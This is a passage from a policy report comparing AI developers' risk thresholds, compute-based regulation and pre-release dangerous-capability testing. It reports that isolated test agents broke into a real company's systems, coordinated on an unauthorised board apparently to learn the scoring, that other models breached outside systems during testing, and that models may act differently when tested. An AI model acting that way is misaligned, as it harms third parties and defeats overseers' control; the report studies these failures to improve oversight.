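The higher biological thresholds also differ in whether the weapon must be new. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI asks whether an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but a model also reaches the same tier if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without a human.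 A model that ran a robotic laboratory and produced a well-known regulated pathogen would therefore reach OpenAI's top tier but not Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which requires a new weapon.

Both companies measure against a fixed baseline, 2021 for OpenAI's lower threshold and the best AI models of 2023 for Anthropic's higher one. This is sensible because, if each model were compared only with its predecessor, models could go from giving the public harmless advice to giving it useful help with weapons through a series of small improvements, none of which appeared to add much.

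OpenAI starts with tests, which a later section describes, and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high one doesn't prove the model has reached it, so OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming and outside evaluations before making what it calls a holistic judgment. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as if it has. It reasoned this way about cyberattacks in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its model Astra.

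Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide the question, and asks for strong arguments instead. This leaves much to judgment, as its thresholds for automated AI research show. In early February 2026 Anthropic was still using an older threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy has a different threshold, which Anthropic can meet if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. In a November filing, the company told investors that it had met this newer threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded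 in the document accompanying its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, so Anthropic as a company can cross the threshold before any of its models does.

Crossing a biological threshold has different consequences too. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections: filters on dangerous requests, controlled exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against model theft. At the higher threshold, it extends protections of at least that strength to more uses and warns policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It also recommends a higher security standard for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to meeting it alone.

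OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the lower level, and also during development for models at the higher level. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deployment until OpenAI has reduced it.

Anthropic's first policy was closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the first policy's principle as a conditional commitment to stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a given capability. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do from what it thinks everyone should do. Calvin objects, among other things, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Anthropic replies that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. OpenAI's rules may change too, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging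 Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Persuasion and the case for a short list

OpenAI's beta framework had a threshold for persuasion. At its highest level, a model could produce content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category because it decided that persuasion did not meet its five new criteria for tracking a capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises these as requiring the danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

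The change was part of a larger revision that divided safety specialists. Some welcomed its clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns (Fortune, 2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society must deal with many of the effects of persuasion, but he thought OpenAI should still watch for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

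Three months later, the EU Code listed harmful manipulation among its four specified risks, and in September Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now names manipulation, as the Code requires, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will catch influence campaigns better than testing before release. This is reasonable for propaganda, because a campaign depends on how people spread the material. It is less convincing for a model persuasive enough to manipulate its developer's own staff, because monitoring that begins at release may start too late.

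This dispute is good evidence that the lists are not simply copies. Two leading developers made opposite decisions about the same danger in the same year, and one of them published the criteria it used.

Those criteria are also the best argument for a short list. A pandemic can kill millions, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so it makes sense to deal with that risk before the model is public. Many other harms are easier to notice and correct. A threshold also has to be measurable. If a developer promises to stop when its model becomes "too corrosive of public trust", no outsider can tell whether it has kept the promise. Few people can design a credible test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and an institute with a dozen staff would do poor work on thirty subjects.

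A framework covers only part of a developer's safety programme. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and wants to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's concerns with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and privacy, for which other laws exist.

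The weak part of the argument is requiring a danger to meet all five criteria. A harm can be plausible, severe and new, yet stay off OpenAI's list because nobody has worked out how to measure it, and being left off may mean it attracts less of the research that would produce a measure. OpenAI partly addresses this with "Research Categories", which cover dangers it is still learning to test for, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform, but it did not make persuasion one of them.

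### What the list leaves out

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues began in 2024 by combining existing lists, sorts AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The common list falls mostly within two domains, malicious use and failures of AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers crime using AI-generated content, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and threats to people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

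The clearest omission is harm that builds up gradually, which the definitions in California and New York exclude. If an AI system gives bad medical advice and 200 patients die over two years, each in a separate case, there is no single incident with more than 50 victims. Psychological harm usually takes this form. A chatbot might make many lonely users more isolated, or encourage delusions in a few, without ever causing an event with a specific date. OpenAI's criterion that harm be immediate or irreversible would also exclude much of this harm, though not a suicide.

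Thresholds also apply to one model or one developer at a time. Suppose AI purchasing agents at hundreds of hospitals read the same rumour of a shortage and all order the same drug within an hour. They could create the shortage, and patients could die, even though every agent did what its hospital wanted and every model was below every threshold. The MIT repository has a separate subdomain for risks from interacting agents, but none of the six documents has a threshold for them.

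The lists only partly cover concentration of power. None has a threshold for a company or government that uses AI lawfully to gain control over everyone else. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a developer's chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. An overseer who wanted to add this risk to the common list could start with that threshold.

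The EU Code gives overseers the best opportunity to go beyond the list. Signatories must assess its four specified risks and also search for others that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written within weeks of the Code, treats the four as primary and commits the developer to looking for more. OpenAI describes a broad search that draws on outside experts, industry and governments, but its framework has the same four categories as the Code. OpenAI may have considered psychological harm and rejected it for good reasons, or it may have stopped searching once it had covered everything the Code specified. The AI Office could find out by asking OpenAI to show which other risks it considered.

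## Training compute as the common trigger for regulation

A developer has to assess the dangers on the common list only if the law covers its models. In the EU, California and New York, that depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. News reports sometimes mistake this total for a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, for example, described the American threshold as a number of calculations per second.

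### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but they have to decide which developers to regulate before anyone has tested the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance because they have to reserve chips and settle the size of the model and its dataset before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the AI Act's recitals, developers are therefore expected to know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) puts the cost of training a model at roughly $10 million for the EU's threshold and roughly $100 million for the American one. A high threshold therefore automatically spares universities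 and small firms. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train models at the frontier, and they do it once or twice a year.

Compute was also a fairly good guide to capability when lawmakers chose it. For about a decade, the best models had mostly been those trained with the most compute, and the largest training runs were doubling in size about every six months.

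### The thresholds in force

The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the California Legislature's SB 53, and the final RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate.

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the Commission can designate models below the threshold | In force |
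| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 operations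 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's preliminary figure for this lower threshold was 10^22, a tenth of the final one.

California and New York make compute part of the definition of a "frontier model", so evidence that a model is harmless does not exempt it from the law. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and follow a safety framework.

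New York originally defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. That test would have covered a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing. New York then adopted California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster explains, under which the same laboratory does not have to write a framework, however capable its models are.

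### Where 10^26 came from

According to KSL, the people who drafted the early rules chose 10^26 to separate the best systems of the time from a more powerful next generation, and they admitted that it was an imperfect starting point. This explains why they chose a figure above the training runs of 2023, but not why the same figure should still be right two or three years later.

The later state laws look copied. The executive order called training compute "a quantity of computing power" and counted it in "integer or floating-point operations". California used both phrases in 2025, with the same threshold, and New York took them from California. The mention of integers suggests copying, because a lawmaker starting from scratch could easily have left it out, as the EU did. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says the similarities between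 the two state laws "aren’t accidental" and expects many other states to adopt them wholesale.

The executive order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower than its main one, but neither state adopted an equivalent. Both state laws also count a model as frontier only if it has broad training data and a general purpose, so a specialised model for designing viruses could fall outside both laws no matter how much compute its developer used.

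The EU also uses training compute, but the threshold it settled on only weeks after the American order was ten times lower.

### Estimating a model's compute

For an ordinary language model, engineers use a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

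Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is above the EU threshold but only about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of nearly the same size, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimates its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25.

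Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts just those "active" ones. With 49 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 5.9 × 10^24

This model is below both thresholds. It would cross the EU threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens and the American one at about 340 trillion. But if it had 500 billion parameters in total and a regulator used that figure by mistake, the compute estimate would be 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The token counts in both cases are illustrative, since many developers keep the real ones secret.

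Regulators depend on developers to report training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to check that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

### How capability escapes the count

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year, then after two years a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The EU's lawmakers expected something like this. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware do.

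The Chinese developer DeepSeek soon provided a real case with its V3 model, released in December 2024. It reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the formula, a third of the EU threshold. A month later it released R1, a further-trained version of V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics in DeepSeek's own tests.

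Much of R1's improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers do this after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. California's and New York's laws explicitly count reinforcement learning. But the formula based on parameters and tokens leaves it out, so outsiders who rely on that formula will underestimate the total. An operation used for reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning much more than one used for pre-training.

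Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, found in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from additional training after pre-training than from a larger pre-training run. Both models were probably above the EU threshold, so GPT-5 probably didn't avoid regulation by using less compute, but the example shows that compute can rank two models from the same company in the wrong order of capability. Epoch expected OpenAI's training runs to grow again, so the reversal may be temporary.

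Companies that modify someone else's model have even more room to avoid a provider's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on those duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to train a new model past the EU threshold.

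In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. The EU partly deals with this by treating smaller variants of general-purpose models as general-purpose too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), though that status alone brings only the lighter duties.

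An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 limited this rule to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. New York then dropped the rule when it rewrote the act to match California's, which had no such rule. The omission matters most when a different company does the distilling, because the original developer already has duties for the larger model. It is also a shared blind spot in the strict sense, because New York had already enacted a reasonable rule that would have covered these models.

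A model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer each question, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. This computation is called inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU and American rules and a British code of practice and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used more inference, though this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

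Adding inference compute to the total would hardly help. The model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations to write one token. Making 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, each 50,000 tokens long, would take it about 5 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. Yet the best of the 1,000 answers could be far better than the first.

Tools add capability without any training. Ansari notes that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once it has tools, memory and access to outside systems. Autonomy and access to tools don't change the compute total, though the AI Act recognises that they can affect systemic risk, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out.

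Developers can also combine models, and the laws count each model's training compute separately. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models. Both were presumably above the EU threshold, but someone could build a similar agent from two smaller models that each fall below it.

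### Different numbers, same omissions

The EU's lower threshold catches some models that the American ones miss, including the 400-billion-parameter model above. But it gives no extra protection against a model whose danger comes from something other than its training compute. The model with 49 billion active parameters has the same training compute whether it answers one question at a time, makes 1,000 attempts or controls a laboratory robot. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento would both find it below their thresholds. Because they would be relying on the same calculation, their agreement would not be independent evidence that the model needs no special scrutiny.

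Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. These range from 10^22 FLOP, above which training would need a licence or monitoring, to 10^27, above which it would be banned. A threshold of 10^22 would catch the smaller model in the example and probably many distilled ones, but also many harmless models. One proposal has a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, which would let regulators notice a small model that had received unusually heavy reinforcement learning. Counting post-training compute separately does more to close the gap than changing the threshold for total compute.

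### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats training compute as an indicator of risk that regulators and courts could use alongside other evidence. Like most defenders of compute thresholds, it does not claim that compute measures danger. Even Ansari, who thinks training thresholds are insufficient, accepts them as a useful way to identify models that need a closer look. A threshold is cheap to apply, developers can predict whether a model will cross it, and regulators can save expensive tests for the models above it.

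Later tests can clear the harmless models that a compute threshold catches, but they can't find dangerous models below the threshold, because those models aren't selected for testing. California's lawmakers acknowledged this problem in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. Neither California's law nor New York's has a procedure for covering a particular model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

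Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model, or one that becomes dangerous when given tools, so on paper this power covers most of what a compute threshold misses.

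A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, which does not have to prove that the model is capable because the Act presumes it. Below 10^25, Commission staff have to notice the model and gather the evidence themselves. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) had already described the Commission as under-resourced for this work.

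Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models. That is sensible for such a small unit, but if its staff identify those providers mainly from the notifications they receive, they will start with a list of companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

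## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

After a developer or regulator decides a model needs scrutiny, the usual next step is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something seriously harmful or help someone else do it. Someone picks a risk from the common list and imagines how the harm would happen. Evaluators build a test that represents one step toward that harm, run the model, and compare the result with a threshold. The developer then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The table shows this sequence at a developer, at a government institute and in the EU's Code of Practice.

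| Step | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk | Biological weapons, for example | Cyberattack, for example | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer finds |
| Imagine the harm | A novice makes a known pathogen with the model's help | An attacker inside a company's network sets a model to work | The developer writes scenarios for each risk |
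| Test a step | Tests with telling scores set in advance | A simulated attack | Model evaluations |
| Compare | Capability thresholds | Earlier models and human experts' working time | Risk tiers that the developer defines |
| Decide | The company decides on release and safeguards | No power to decide | The developer goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |

The overseers' shared sequence is weak evidence of copying, since almost any engineer worried about a rare disaster would work this way. Their choices within that sequence are stronger evidence, because they mostly test for the same few abilities, above all hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and mostly do so shortly before release.

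A test reveals more when the step it measures closely resembles the real thing. Scale AI's 600 chemistry questions, for example, are meant to show how much a novice could gain from a model. The best models answered about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop, but a criminal with correct answers would still need materials, a workplace and practical skill. Two other tests more closely resemble the harm they are meant to assess.

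### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database, and groups the steps into nine milestones so evaluators can measure partial progress. The model being tested works alone with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

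AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a multi-step cyber test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average, and the other seven averaged only about 18 steps.

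The institute then tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the later version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

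A single success is enough to prove that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators had also told the model to attack, so the result does not show whether it would do so unasked.

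Failures are harder to interpret. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers that came first. The institute warned that this failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. Results were also still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a patient attacker with more money might do better than the test suggests.

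AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for anyone to estimate how long a task they can handle. The cap allows comparisons over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. An overseer who reads the scores as a measure of danger would be using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

### Novices in a laboratory

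For biology, the most direct public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

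On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI brought no significant benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the estimated chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

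The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it could have missed a real one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025. That is useful evidence against the claim that those models could turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks.

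The trial does not show what an expert could do with AI, or what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. They also had no specialised biology software or automated equipment, which might make one easier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

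The study's most important finding for overseers may be the gap between how well models scored on written tests and how much they helped with laboratory work. The same generation of models had outperformed experts on biology questions, yet participants struggled to get correct genetic sequences from them, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. If every overseer relied on written questions, they would all tend to make the same mistake of overestimating how much these models helped beginners, even though they were all looking for the risk.

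Few overseers could run such a trial before each release. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the work ended. Funding is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund this trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### From voluntary test to gate in the United States

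In the United States, testing before release began by agreement with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

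On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

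Ten days later the government used export controls to restrict access to two models anyway. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, although the directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Fable 5 was already public, so this was a withdrawal rather than a delayed release. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that after the government relented, Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

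In late June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, according to press reports that Hashim summarises in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim called this a de facto licensing regime. He welcomed the government's willingness to act, but complained that it had no defined standard for a safe model. One reported reason for the delay was that officials needed time to finish their testing framework.

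Officials completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Its tests assess whether models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The government decided to share the details only with participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) worried that this could give those companies a head start. CAISI's public reports have been on hold since officials ordered a pause in June, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

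Secrecy helps because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. A classified test could also cover dangers that other overseers miss. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Outsiders cannot check whether it does. If it does, the government has added legal and political weight to the existing tests without adding much variety.

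### Harm during a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while the company was still testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

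Even a careful decision about release could not have prevented this. The score would not have helped much either, because an agent that can break into a real company has the ability the evaluation was meant to detect. The harm came from the agents using that ability against a real company without being told to. Nolan reports that by early August Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed that their models had breached other organizations' systems during testing.

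On 16 October, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for such cases. They defined a new kind of incident, in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The new definition corrects part of the framework that overseers had inherited from information security, which assumes an outside attacker.

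The agencies also recommend that a developer start or resume a training run or evaluation only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Leaders would thus make the kind of decision they make before a release, but much earlier. A company that followed the advice would have to consider what its agents could access before it measured their capabilities.

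### Limits the tests share

Evaluators can test only for routes to harm that somebody has imagined. The British institute imagined an attacker who gives a model access to a network, and Hong and colleagues imagined a beginner working alone. Both are sensible choices, but neither test would detect the housing-office agent that wrote to applicants' employers without permission. Overseers who share an assumption about how harm happens can build entirely different tests and still miss the same danger.

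Treating release as the moment of danger also overlooks what happens inside the company beforehand. Under the American order, the government's 30 days come before a model goes to trusted partners, but the developer's staff may already have been using it for months. Some rules apply earlier. OpenAI has rules on safeguards during development, and the EU Code calls for lighter tests at set points before release.

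A model can also fail because the evaluators had too little time to find out what it could do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Because developers put most evaluators under the same time pressure, the evaluators will tend to make the same kind of mistake and find too little. If two of them fail to find a dangerous ability in a week, their agreement is weaker evidence that the ability is absent than it appears.

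Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which would affect every overseer who relies on behavioral tests.

### What tests have changed

Defenders of testing can reply that imperfect tests have still changed decisions. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. The British results then gave outsiders independent evidence that this caution was reasonable. OpenAI later tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are weaker examples because the government acted against Fable 5 after its release and against GPT-5.6 before the government's own framework was ready.

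The reply is persuasive when a model scores high on a test of a dangerous capability. A developer that sees its model take over a simulated network has good reason to add safeguards, even if a real network would be harder to take over. The reply is much less persuasive when a developer treats a low score as permission to release the model. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about safety, but that it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

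Overseers are now adding to the tests. AISI is building simulations with active defenders, which should show whether a model succeeds only when nobody is trying to stop it. The EU Code requires developers to monitor their models after release, when users may find ways to cause harm that no evaluator imagined. Monitoring cannot replace testing for a danger like an epidemic, or when the developer has let anyone download the model and cannot withdraw it.

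Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used them for decades, and Google DeepMind's framework calls for them when a model reaches certain thresholds. A test score can be part of the evidence, but the developer must also state the assumptions that connect the score to the claim of safety.

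For the July evaluation, for example, a safety case might have required OpenAI to argue that its agents could not reach systems outside the test. An independent reviewer could have challenged that claim before the agents tried to reach those systems. But this would have helped only if OpenAI had written the safety case before the evaluation began. A reviewer who worked only from the common list of risks also might not have thought to question the test itself.

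## Test software and evaluation firms used by many overseers

Overseers often share ideas about what is dangerous, as well as the programs, questions and firms they use to test for it. A fault in any of these can mislead several overseers at once, even if each is competent and independent. Suppose three institutes test the same model for hacking ability. They have separate staff and don't discuss their results, but all three use a program that marks an answer wrong unless it is in a certain format, and this model uses a different one. Each institute sees a low score and concludes that the model is a poor hacker. Their government will be more confident with three matching reports than with one, although all three depend on the same scoring rule.

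The table lists the parts of a test in which a model has to find a flaw planted in software. Overseers often have all of these parts in common except the report.

| Part | In this test | Who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Programs with planted flaws, and the correct answers | Anyone who downloads the set or hires the firm that wrote it |
| Running program | Sends each task to the model and carries out its commands | Everyone who uses the same testing software |
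| Tools and environment | A command line and a simulated network | All clients of the firm that hosts them |
| Scoring | Compares the model's answer with the correct one, or has another model mark it | Usually everyone who uses the question set |
| Report | Explains what the score means | Normally nobody, since each overseer writes its own |

An overseer can use its own judgment when it writes its report, but it won't know that the test software rejected good answers unless somebody reads the transcripts.

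### Inspect and other testing programs

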